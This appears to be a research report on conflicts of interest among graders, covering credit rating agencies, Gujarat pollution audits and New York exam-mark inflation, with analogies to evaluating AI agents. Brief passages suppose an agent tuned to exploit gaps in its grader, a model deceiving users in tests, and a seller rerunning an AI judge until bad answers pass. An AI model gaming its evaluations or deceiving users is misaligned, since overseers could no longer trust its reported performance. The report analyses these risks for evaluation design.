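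Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, compared Moody's and S&P's first ratings of 9,550 bonds issued between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 927 came from companies that were important holdings of Berkshire or Davis, both shareholders in Moody's. After adjustment for issuers' size, debts and other features, Moody's rated those bonds 0.467 notches higher, relative to S&P, than it rated other bonds. The difference was larger for companies held by Berkshire than for those held by Davis, which had a smaller stake in Moody's. The higher ratings saved the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest.

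Moody's was also slower to downgrade companies that were important holdings of one of Moody's two main shareholders. For these companies, it took 71 days longer, relative to S&P, to make downgrades that both agencies eventually made.

To test whether Moody's and Buffett simply favoured the same sound companies, Kedia and colleagues looked at bonds from before Moody's was listed. They found no favourable treatment of companies that Berkshire and Davis already held. In an earlier paper, *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that Moody's became more generous in general after its listing. That general change can't explain the main ownership result, which compares bonds issued in the same period.

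None of the 927 bonds defaulted within two years, so Kedia and colleagues could not use defaults to test whether Moody's knew more about its shareholders' companies than about others. Instead, they estimated each company's default risk from its market value and debts, and examined how the price of insurance against default moved when Moody's changed a rating. They found little sign that Moody's knew more about its shareholders' companies. This is weaker than the Indian evidence, because failing to detect better knowledge doesn't prove there was none. Rajgopal told Emory Business that the study does not prove analysts deliberately altered ratings, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke."

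There is less evidence of favourable treatment by S&P, and the published version of *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) describes it as weak. S&P's parent company, McGraw-Hill, had a comparable shareholder for much less time.

This kind of bias can arise without anyone ordering it. Berkshire and Davis disclosed their large holdings in public filings, so analysts could easily see which companies mattered to them. Meta's lack of voting rights in Scale AI is therefore only partly reassuring.

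### The case that issuer-pays improved ratings

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switches in the 1970s and reached a more favourable conclusion. An issuer that hires an agency has a reason to share unpublished information with it. Bonsall found that agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default after they started charging issuers, compared with agencies that still charged investors. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies also later earned higher profits. On this account, S&P raised its ratings after 1974 because it had learned that some borrowers were safer than it had thought.

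The two accounts are partly compatible, because ratings can rank borrowers well and still be too high. If an agency learns enough to rank every borrower correctly but rates each one a notch too high, its ratings will be better at identifying which companies are likely to default. But an investor who thinks a BBB means a 2.3% chance of default will underestimate the risk. The accuracy measure used for Epic's sepsis model also captures only ranking, so adding five points to every patient's score would not change the result.

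Researchers still disagree about why S&P's ratings rose. Better information alone doesn't explain a higher average, because it should reveal bad news as well as good, a point Baghai and Becker make about consulting. It could explain the rise if S&P had previously marked borrowers down for uncertainty, or if issuers volunteered mainly good news. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found is also ambiguous, because the high-fee and lower-quality bonds that gave S&P the most reason to be generous may also have been the ones it had the most to learn about. Bonsall's results on defaults and profits make it likely that borrowers deserved at least part of the increase.

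The Indian and Moody's studies are compatible with Bonsall because they measure a different effect. Almost all the ratings they compare came from agencies that charged issuers, so the differences in those ratings came from consulting income and ownership on top of the ordinary fee. An agency could learn useful information from being hired by an issuer and still favour the clients that are worth most to it.

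Later comparisons also suggest that who pays an agency doesn't alone determine how strict or accurate its ratings are. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charged investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. According to Penn State, a later study that Bonsall co-wrote found that agencies rated higher-risk companies more accurately and conservatively.

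There is good evidence that a client's interests affect individual rating decisions. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examines loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under one $2.25 billion loan to Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. In the study, when the cost of a downgrade rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, or about a quarter of its average level. This should not have happened if agencies ignored their clients' costs.

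Agencies were most reluctant to downgrade the clients that were potentially most profitable. They were also reluctant after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles. Among companies with the same rating, those for which a downgrade would be expensive were closer to default by a standard estimate. So some ratings are too generous even in ordinary corporate lending, where agencies have long experience and plenty of information.

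### Mortgage securities before 2008

The agencies' worst failure involved products they had helped to design. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought many home loans, often subprime (made to people with weak credit), and sold investors bonds that were paid from the loan repayments. Banks divided these bonds into layers. If homeowners defaulted, the lowest layer absorbed the losses first, so the top layer could receive an AAA rating even though the loans were risky.

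The size of the AAA layer depended on how much the agency thought the loans could lose in a severe downturn. If a bank pools $100 million of loans and the agency estimates that they could lose 20%, the bank can sell $80 million of AAA bonds. If the agency lowers its estimate to 15%, the bank can sell $85 million, which benefits the bank because investors accept less interest on AAA bonds. If losses then reach 25%, AAA bondholders lose about 6% of their money if the bank sold $80 million of the bonds, and about 12% if it sold $85 million.

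A bank could adjust a security's layers or mix of loans until the agency's model gave the rating the bank wanted. Agencies made this easier by advising banks on how to reach that rating and then rating the resulting securities. US regulators banned this practice in 2009. A bank could meet the standard by exploiting whatever the model left out, and an agent that Mercor has tuned could meet its standard in the same way.

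Agencies also faced more commercial pressure when rating mortgage securities than when rating corporate bonds. According to webinar slides from Competition Policy International, the issuer-pays model caused few problems before 2000 partly because there were thousands of separate issuers, so an agency that offended one would lose little. A bank that arranged many mortgage deals could take far more business elsewhere. Herpfer and Maturana cite studies in which agencies gave more optimistic ratings to securities from large clients and, when facing competition, rated securities higher than their own models supported.

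Moody's may have chosen its analysts to suit the clients whose securities it rated. Kedia and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that a managing director quadrupled Moody's share of the market for rating home-loan securities. He did so by replacing nearly all the analysts in the group with people willing to apply a new and potentially laxer method.

House prices then fell across the country, and securities that had looked well protected failed together. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) compares S&P's ratings with forecasts from the bank UBS. In July 2008, UBS predicted that 257 of 480 widely followed subprime bonds would lose their entire principal, and all 257 eventually did. At the time of the forecast, S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade, including five at AA.

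Lucas uses these ratings to argue that payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation. Sales of new subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P could no longer win fees in that market by keeping old ratings high. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, because decades of easy income had given the company little reason to be good at judging credit.

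Lack of skill probably contributed, but S&P had other reasons to delay. A downgrade meant admitting an earlier mistake, and the banks that had arranged the securities could still bring S&P other business. Lucas also had a stake in the comparison, having worked on the UBS research that makes S&P's ratings look so bad. Even so, changing who pays graders would not by itself make them competent. A common fund for evaluating AI models would have the same limitation.

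### Why AI agents are harder to check

The rating of mortgage securities is the closest historical parallel to a company grading the AI agents it builds. The company's conflict of interest is more direct, because it earns money from selling the agent, while a rating agency earned fees for rating bonds and, in some cases, for advice.

Inflated grades for agents are also harder to expose than inflated bond ratings. Everyone can see whether a bond eventually defaults, but there may never be a comparable event for an agent that writes briefs or answers customers. The seller may also replace the agent every few months, so evidence about one version can arrive after people have stopped using it.

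Researchers studying credit ratings had another advantage, because several agencies had rated the same bond on equivalent scales. All three main studies relied on this to measure rating inflation. Agents rarely have two independent grades for the same work, and sellers define terms such as "resolution" differently. Clients could create a similar record by having two unrelated graders score the same sample of an agent's work, then checking both scores against later events, such as a reversed payment.

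That would work best for common failures. A developer's underestimate of catastrophic risk, like an overgenerous AAA, could go unexposed for years.

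## Reforms of credit rating agencies and what they changed

After the 2008 crisis, US lawmakers and regulators tried to make credit ratings more reliable but still let borrowers choose and pay the agencies that rated them. The SEC tightened its rules on conflicts of interest in 2009. In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which increased the penalties for bad ratings. Most of the evidence on these reforms comes from ordinary corporate debt, because the private market in mortgage securities almost vanished after the crisis.

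### Advice and feedback

Rule 17g-5(c)(5) bars an agency from rating a borrower or security if the agency or an affiliate has advised the borrower or issuer to change its structure, assets, debts or activities. Commenters including Fitch and Moody's suggested information barriers between an agency and its affiliates instead. The SEC replied that an advisory affiliate would do well only if its clients got the ratings they wanted, and that the same group would control both businesses. The evidence from India supports the SEC, since agencies there had such barriers and still gave consulting clients higher ratings.

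Advice is harder to separate from feedback. An analyst is allowed to tell a bank that its pool of home loans is too concentrated in one region for the rating it wants, but not how to change the mix of loans. The bank must work that out and submit a new pool, which the agency treats as a new deal. Agencies also generally make their models available, so a bank can test many pools before submitting one.

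The ban therefore stops an agency from judging its own advice, but banks can still tune securities to the agency's model. Some critics wanted to prohibit changes to a security once the rating process had begun. The SEC refused because investors look for particular ratings, and a security that narrowly missed one might not sell. It also argued that public rating methods help investors judge the agencies.

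Investors see only the final version of a security, so rating agencies could be more open by publishing how many versions the bank submitted and what rating the first would have received. An AI evaluator faces a similar problem. It can tell a developer that a model deceived users in 8% of tests, but if it also designs the fix, it will be grading its own work in the next evaluation.

Nobody seems to have measured the ban's effect on ratings, and an agency can help a client without giving advice. SEC examiners found that one agency had delayed downgrading several deals so the issuers could restructure them and avoid the downgrade, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters*.

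### Keeping analysts away from fees

Since the 2009 reforms, staff who determine ratings or design rating methods may not negotiate fees with clients. The SEC included the designers because someone who sells ratings might hesitate to make a model stricter. An international code of conduct, by contrast, covered only staff directly involved in the rating process. Analysts also can't accept gifts, although a client may provide pens and refreshments worth up to $25 at a meeting. In 2014, the SEC added a ban aimed at conflicts between rating work and sales or marketing.

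Separation is harder for small agencies because they have fewer people to divide the work between, and the SEC offered to consider exemptions for them. Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies comply. MLex notes in *US SEC's credit-rating agency report fails to name rules violators* that the SEC withholds the names of agencies that broke the rules from its examination reports, although the law doesn't require it to. This protects those agencies from the loss of reputation that is supposed to keep them honest.

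Even perfectly separating analysts from fee discussions might not achieve much, because analysts can still know which clients matter to the agency. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies' reluctance to make downgrades that cost clients money changed little from 2001 to 2016. That reluctance should have weakened if the 2009 staffing rules had removed most of the commercial pressure on analysts, although the finding is not a direct test of those rules.

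### Disclosing who pays

US rating agencies must publicly disclose the types of conflict they have, such as payment by issuers. Each must also send the SEC an annual list of its 20 largest customers and the revenue from each, including from services other than ratings. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lets an agency ask the SEC to keep this list confidential, so an investor may never learn how much a borrower pays the agency that rates it. India's public disclosures about consulting were more useful because they allowed researchers to detect favourable treatment.

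The same US rules bar an agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue the year before. This places almost no limit on a large agency, since one with $4 billion in revenue can be paid nearly $400 million by a single client. The rule mainly affects small agencies, and by 2009 the SEC had temporarily exempted two of them, LACE Financial and Realpoint.

Better disclosure would probably help some investors more than others. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks charged higher interest on loans whose terms gave agencies more reason to avoid a downgrade. When the average cost of a downgrade rose by one standard deviation, the interest margin rose by about 6%. About a year after the loans began, much of this extra return had disappeared from their market prices, which suggests that later buyers did not allow for the agencies' bias. Only 75 loans had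 market prices, so this result is tentative. Mutual funds that buy such loans may depend on ratings more than the original banks do and be worse at spotting generous ones.

### Giving rivals the data

An agency that issues an unrequested rating has no client to please on that deal, but it needs the same information as the agency the issuer hired. According to the law firm Chapman, concerns about rating shopping led the SEC to create a duty to share this information in December 2009. When a bank that arranges a loan-backed security gives data to the agency it hired, it must at the same time post the data on a password-protected website, where other registered agencies can use it to rate the security. Mondaq (2009) reported that the SEC expected these ratings to counterbalance the influence banks gain by choosing agencies.

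An agency that opens the files on ten or more securities in a year must have rated at least 10% of them to keep its access the next year. This discourages agencies from browsing their rivals' deals without rating them. But an agency that examines 100 deals and publishes ratings only on the five it thinks are overrated would also lose its access.

Money is probably a bigger obstacle. Nobody has to pay for an unrequested rating, and a harsh one could lose the agency future work from the same bank. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page records a public discussion in 2013 of how effective the system was. According to Private Banker International, the SEC's annual report that year noted that agencies were publishing unsolicited commentary on ratings. Commentary costs less to produce than a rating and can warn investors, but it is easier to ignore. AI developers could share their transcripts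 with every qualified evaluator, but the same problem would arise unless someone paid the evaluators to read them.

### Heavier penalties under Dodd-Frank

Agencies had long argued in court that their ratings were opinions protected by the right to free speech. Investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under Dodd-Frank, they can instead show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Act also lets the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings are inaccurate.

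Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found that ratings became stricter but not more informative after the Act. They compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 until the Act with ratings from July 2010 to May 2012. After they adjusted for other factors, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade rose by 19%. If 30% of bonds were rated below investment grade before the Act, that increase would bring the share to about 34%.

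Downgrades also had less effect on prices after the Act. Before it, bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% after a downgrade and share prices by 2.46%. Afterwards, they fell by 0.65% and 1.25%. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. Investors may sue over a highly rated bond that defaults, but hardly anyone challenges a low rating on a bond that is repaid. An agency can therefore protect itself by giving lower ratings, which makes its downgrades less informative to investors.

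Their third measure is less convincing. They count a "false warning" whenever a bond rated below investment grade does not default within a year, and the odds of a false warning rose by 84%. But a rating that low does not predict a default within a year. In the Indian data, about 95% of companies rated BB did not default the next year, and all of them would count as false warnings.

The price reactions are better evidence, although the earlier period included the financial crisis, when a downgrade may have carried more alarming news. Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for economic conditions and found no similar drop in bond prices' response to upgrades. But De Haan (2017) found that the three largest agencies' ratings performed better after the crisis. Dodd-Frank probably lowered ratings, but it is less certain that the law made them less useful.

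Excessive strictness can also do harm. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that after the Act, companies with low ratings reduced their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies. A law that punished AI evaluators only for missing dangers could likewise encourage them to exaggerate small ones.

Another penalty failed almost immediately. Dodd-Frank made agencies liable as experts for ratings that issuers included in the official documents for a new security, so the agencies refused to let issuers include them. The market for securities backed by loans then froze, and the SEC suspended its requirement that issuers of those securities include ratings in the documents. The liability still applied to corporate bonds, but the agencies avoided it by continuing to refuse. They could do this because the market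 depended on their ratings and nobody could make them take part.

### Agencies' behaviour after the settlements

S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle the US government's case over its pre-crisis ratings of mortgage products. Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017. Both agencies also renewed their commitment to producing good ratings. Herpfer and Maturana tested whether S&P's settlement changed how agencies treated borrowers with rating-dependent loans.

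The data covered 1,988 loans to 510 borrowers. The strictest test compared the same loan at different times, which was possible because the cost of a further downgrade changes as the rating moves. When that cost rose by one standard deviation, the quarterly chance of a downgrade fell by 1.43 percentage points, more than half the average of 2.57%.

Kraft (2015), which Herpfer and Maturana cite, had found fewer downgrades among companies with rating-dependent loans than among companies whose interest rates depended on accounting ratios. But companies that expected to do well may have chosen rating-dependent loans. Herpfer and Maturana largely avoided this problem by comparing the same loan over time. As a further check, they examined loans tied to accounting ratios, where a downgrade would not raise the interest rate, and found no similar reluctance to downgrade.

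The settlement did not noticeably weaken agencies' reluctance to downgrade. The data end in December 2016, before Moody's settled, so they cover only seven full quarters after S&P's settlement and might not show a modest change. But Herpfer and Maturana also found no change after 2008, when agencies already faced the threat of lawsuits. They note that the SEC has since alleged that clients are again being treated favourably in the revived mortgage market.

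A large fine deters little if the next offence is hard to detect. Among borrowers that agencies did downgrade, a one-standard-deviation increase in the cost delayed the downgrade by about 155 days. An investor would have trouble proving that any particular delay was a favour. In the earlier model's terms, the settlement increased L but probably did little to raise p for this kind of leniency.

These results are compatible with the general fall in ratings after Dodd-Frank. An agency could lower every borrower's rating a little and still be more lenient with those with the most to lose. Herpfer and Maturana's method would detect the favouritism but not the general fall.

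### Competition between agencies

When Congress passed an earlier law on rating agencies in 2006, it found that more competition among them would serve the public, according to a speech by the SEC's Kane (2020). But the large agencies' share of all ratings fell only from 98.8% at the end of 2007 to 96.5% at the end of 2012, Carrier Management (2013) reported.

Competition may also make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings declined more in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, took more business from them. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, Fitch's market share was unrelated to an industry's profitability or to how hard its defaults were to predict, which makes it more likely that competition caused the decline. Competition can reduce what an agency expects to earn in future, which gives it less reason to protect its reputation.

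Dodd-Frank's effects fit this explanation. The odds of a rating below investment grade more than doubled after the Act where Fitch had the smallest market share and S&P and Moody's had the most future income to protect.

Wang and Xu (2015), in *Race to the Top*, use a mathematical model to show how competition can inflate ratings. Several agencies propose a rating, and the issuer publishes the highest and pays its author an extra fee. If an agency earns a fee f and publishes a rating a for a security whose true value turns out to be x, its gain is

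f − |a − x|

In this model, a rating agency weighs its chance of winning the fee against the damage to its reputation, which grows with the error in its rating. A single agency wins the fee whatever rating it proposes, so it has no reason to exaggerate. When several agencies compete, each can improve its chance of winning by proposing a higher rating. Nobody sees the losing proposals, so they don't damage an agency's reputation, and adding agencies therefore increases the inflation.

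The result reverses if every agency can publish its rating without the issuer's permission. An inflated rating then always damages the agency's reputation, and the agency's chance of earning the fee falls as more rivals enter. This supports sharing data, though the model assumes that agencies will publish and that investors eventually discover the true value. In a third version of the model, where someone other than the issuer pays, every agency reports honestly.

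Smaller agencies have recently gained business in private credit, where insurers can obtain confidential ratings. US insurance regulators found that smaller agencies' confidential ratings were notably higher, on average, than the regulators' own assessments. Kroll, one of these agencies, called the research "statistically unsound", according to press reports in an annex published by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Kroll has an interest in disputing the finding, and Fitch, which drew attention to the study, competes with Kroll. If the regulators are right, new competitors are winning business in the way the model predicts.

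### Ratings paid for by investors

Investors who pay for ratings can want inflated ones too. An insurer may want a bond that pays the interest of a risky one but has the rating of a safe one, because a better rating can reduce the capital the insurer must hold. Fazeli, in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, and found that it gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields. Measured against Moody's ratings of the same bonds, this effect was stronger where a better rating could lower an insurer's capital requirement.

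Egan-Jones may sometimes have been right to think a bond safer than its yield implied, since yields reflect the market's opinion. But that would not easily explain why the difference was larger where insurers benefited most.

When investors pay for ratings, their existing holdings can create another conflict. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li asked graduate business students to rate two companies using the output of a rating model. The students gave higher ratings when an important client of their agency had invested in the company and lower ones when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. Students are not experienced analysts, but working analysts can also know their clients' positions. In January 2013, the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for saying it did not know its subscribers'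 positions when staff knew some of them. In at least three cases, someone had told the founder, who was also the main analyst, about a subscriber's position.

Egan-Jones is still not registered to rate the products on which issuer-paid agencies failed most badly. In August 2026, the SEC declined the firm's application to rate asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to address any concerns and that its existing registrations were unaffected.

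Fazeli concludes that financial rules tied to ratings can lead to inflated ratings no matter who pays for them. The Dodd-Frank Act directed US regulators to rely less on ratings, and there is some evidence that this changed borrowers' behaviour. When S&P and Moody's placed a company on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, a third rating, usually from Fitch, could break the tie. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that after the Act, companies near the line became less likely to seek a third rating, and these ratings had much less effect on borrowing costs. The change reduced one reason to shop for ratings, but insurers' capital rules still depend on ratings.

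The same could happen with AI agents. A client that needs a high safety score to satisfy its insurer may want a generous grader as much as the seller does, in which case having the client pay the grader would not solve the problem.

### The proposal to assign agencies

Dodd-Frank nearly stopped issuers of structured products (securities built from pools of loans or other assets) from choosing their own rating agency. Its Franken amendment required the SEC to study a system in which a public utility or an industry self-regulatory body would assign an agency to each product. The SEC then had to create that system unless it found an alternative that would better serve the public and investors, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

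The SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and received 32 letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. It delivered its study of assigned credit ratings in December 2012, five months late. According to Findknowdo's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, the staff reached no definitive view on which system to adopt. They mainly recommended another discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists no later study of the idea. The proposal therefore seems to have lapsed through indecision, without a trial or a finding that it would fail.

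Having a public body assign rating work to agencies creates several problems. An administrator that wants to reward good agencies must judge their work, but US law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. Assigning work at random would avoid that judgment, but weak agencies would get as much work as strong ones and have less reason to improve. Investors might also take the public body's choice of agency as a government endorsement of the rating.

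The administrator could deal with part of this by admitting only qualified agencies to the draw and removing those whose ratings performed badly. Defaults would take years to reveal the worst agencies, so the administrator would also need experts to recheck a sample of ratings. Wang and Xu's model supports payment by a third party, but a model can't show whether an administrator would choose competent agencies or resist lobbying. A trial could have answered some of these questions, as one did for pollution auditors in Gujarat.

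### What worked and what did not

The evidence of an effect is strongest for Dodd-Frank. Its penalties appear to have made ratings stricter, though perhaps less informative. It also changed how regulations use ratings, which gave companies less reason to seek a third rating. Making agencies liable as experts failed because they could refuse to take part. The settlement with S&P did not measurably reduce favouritism towards borrowers for whom a downgrade would be costly, and competition from Fitch seems to have made ratings worse.

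Barring agencies from rating products they advised on and keeping analysts out of fee negotiations are both sensible rules, but their effects are unknown, although favouritism continued after the fee rule took effect. Data sharing enabled rival agencies to challenge a rating but gave them little reason to do so. Assigning agencies to issuers would have changed an issuer's power over its grader most directly, but the US never tried it, so it remains untested in credit ratings.

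## Pollution audits in Gujarat and self-marked exams in New York

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a system that assigned pollution auditors to factories. New York later stopped schools from marking their own pupils' exams, and the US government replaced some of nursing homes' self-reported figures. All three changes provided evidence on how much the original graders had inflated their assessments and how much of that inflation the new arrangement removed.

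### How factories bought clean reports

Since 1996, the factories in Gujarat with the most potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and take samples of air and waste water. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false readings.

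Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200) and that the average price was about 24,000. Taking all the samples at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in their study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and reporting numbers anyway. The regulator distrusted the audits and did little with them, so factory owners went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the requirement.

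### Assigning the auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per factory, which covered the average cost of doing the work properly. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor. The colleges could not audit these factories themselves, so they weren't competing for the work. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the colleges'.

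Near the end of the second year, the colleges secretly repeated readings at some factories under the old system too. For suspended particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors under the old system reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The next table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

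| | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | According to the auditors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false "compliant" readings, but auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly for one day. That could explain part of the difference between the auditors' and colleges' readings without any false reporting. It can't explain why the difference shrank, because auditors announced their visits under both systems.

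In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the change can't be explained only by the new system attracting more honest auditors. This is probably the most important result for AI evaluation, where much of the debate is about which evaluators have enough integrity, because in Gujarat the same firm could be honest or dishonest depending on who chose it, who paid it and whether anyone checked.

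Honest graders don't help if the party they grade can avoid the test. About three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the factories that submitted none included especially dirty ones.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary) lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

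The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Factories only slightly over the limit had less reason to cut pollution, since an honest audit was unlikely to bring a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

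The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same factories had polluted heavily before. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

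### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements, because every factory in the new system got all three. Testing each one separately would have required many more factories.

The parts probably depend on one another. If the researchers had added repeat measurements but let factories keep choosing their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. If they had assigned auditors but left fees below the cost of sampling, auditors would still have skipped samples. If they had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing numbers. A fund that assigned evaluators to AI developers without ever rechecking their work would therefore copy only part of what succeeded in Gujarat.

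The extra pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed at 45,000. Under the new system, reported pollution had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the extra pay began. There was no similar jump under the old system. This suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution and stopped when they were paid for accuracy.

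Other things changed at the same time, however. The researchers had just shown auditors the accuracy scores for their first-year readings, which may have been a warning in itself. They had also drawn a new set of auditors, with 27 firms taking part instead of 18. The pay probably helped, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

Repeat measurements also seem to have improved accuracy on their own. Auditors under the old system did not expect checks, but their reports became more accurate after the colleges repeated readings at one of the factories they had audited.

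Two years may be too short to show how such a system deteriorates. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Someone independent also needs to choose and pay whoever rechecks grades.

### Too many marks of exactly 65

The researchers in Gujarat needed a second measurement to expose false pollution readings, but economists in New York found inflated exam marks without re-marking any papers.

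New York's Regents exams help decide whether pupils graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, and by 2008 most pupils entering high school needed 65 in each of five core subjects. (Earlier pupils could get a lesser diploma with 55.) Teachers at the pupil's school marked the papers, though not necessarily the pupil's own teacher. Under state guidelines, schools had to mark maths and science papers a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. No such rule applied to papers just above 65, so the second marking could correct mistaken fails but not mistaken passes.

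Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million papers by about 515,000 New York City pupils between 2004 and 2010. Across so many papers, the number at each mark should rise and fall smoothly. They fitted a curve to the marks well away from 55 and 65, and used it to estimate how many papers should have scored each mark near those thresholds. There were too few papers just below each threshold and too many at or just above it. Economists call such a pile-up bunching. The estimate of inflated papers is the average of the two discrepancies:

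inflated papers = ½ × (papers missing just below the pass mark + extra papers at or just above it)

Suppose the curve predicts 5,000 papers with marks between 60 and 64, but there are only 2,900, and there are 1,900 more papers than predicted at or just above 65. Averaging the shortfall of 2,100 and the excess of 1,900 gives an estimate of 2,000 inflated papers, or 40% of those that should have narrowly failed.

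The real figure was 44%, or about 6% of all papers. The practice was widespread, but a school near the bottom of the range inflated about 24% of its near misses, while one near the top inflated about 56%.

This method works only if pupils can't aim for exactly 65, since accurate aim would produce the same pattern even with honest marking. Pupils had little chance of doing so because only the markers had the chart for converting raw points into final marks. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important pass marks, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores showed no pile-up.

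The second marking may have corrected some genuine errors. But random errors raise marks as often as they lower them, and the schools were in effect fixing only errors that had lowered a mark, and only until the pupil passed. Anthropic's repairs to CORE-Bench raise a similar problem. The solution is to recheck papers on both sides of the pass mark, or a random sample of all papers.

Marks were harder to inflate when questions had clear answers, but inflation still occurred. A chemistry exam in June 2001 was entirely multiple choice, and its marks still clustered at the thresholds, though less than on similar exams with open questions.

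### Banning the second look and moving the marking

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* published analyses of the suspicious marks. A state official admitted that the department had known about the anomalies for some time. In May, the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers that had narrowly failed. In 2012, about half the city's high schools took part in a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked their papers at central sites. By June 2013, all the city's schools were using central marking.

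The table shows the share of near misses that markers turned into passes at the 65 threshold.

| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking for pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking for all | None detected | None detected |

The ban cost almost nothing, and inflation fell by roughly 80% when it took effect. Bad publicity may explain part of the drop, since the newspaper reports had appeared only months earlier. The evidence for central marking is stronger, because both groups of schools in the 2012 comparison had seen the publicity and were under the same ban. Officials did not choose the pilot schools at random, but pupils at those schools had earlier results similar to those elsewhere. Dee and colleagues can't say whether central marking would have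 ended inflation without the ban, since outside markers might also be generous if they could re-mark every exam that fell just short.

The ban has a direct equivalent for AI judges, whose verdicts vary from run to run. Suppose a judge passes 20% of bad answers. If the seller reruns the judge on every answer it fails and accepts a pass from either run, 36% of bad answers will pass (assuming the runs err independently). A contract can prevent this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and requiring the same number for passes and failures.

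### Pupils who gained and pupils who lost

Dee and colleagues used the end of score inflation to estimate how a generous mark affected a pupil. They followed pupils who scored around the pass mark before and after 2011, and used pupils who had passed comfortably to adjust for other changes over time.

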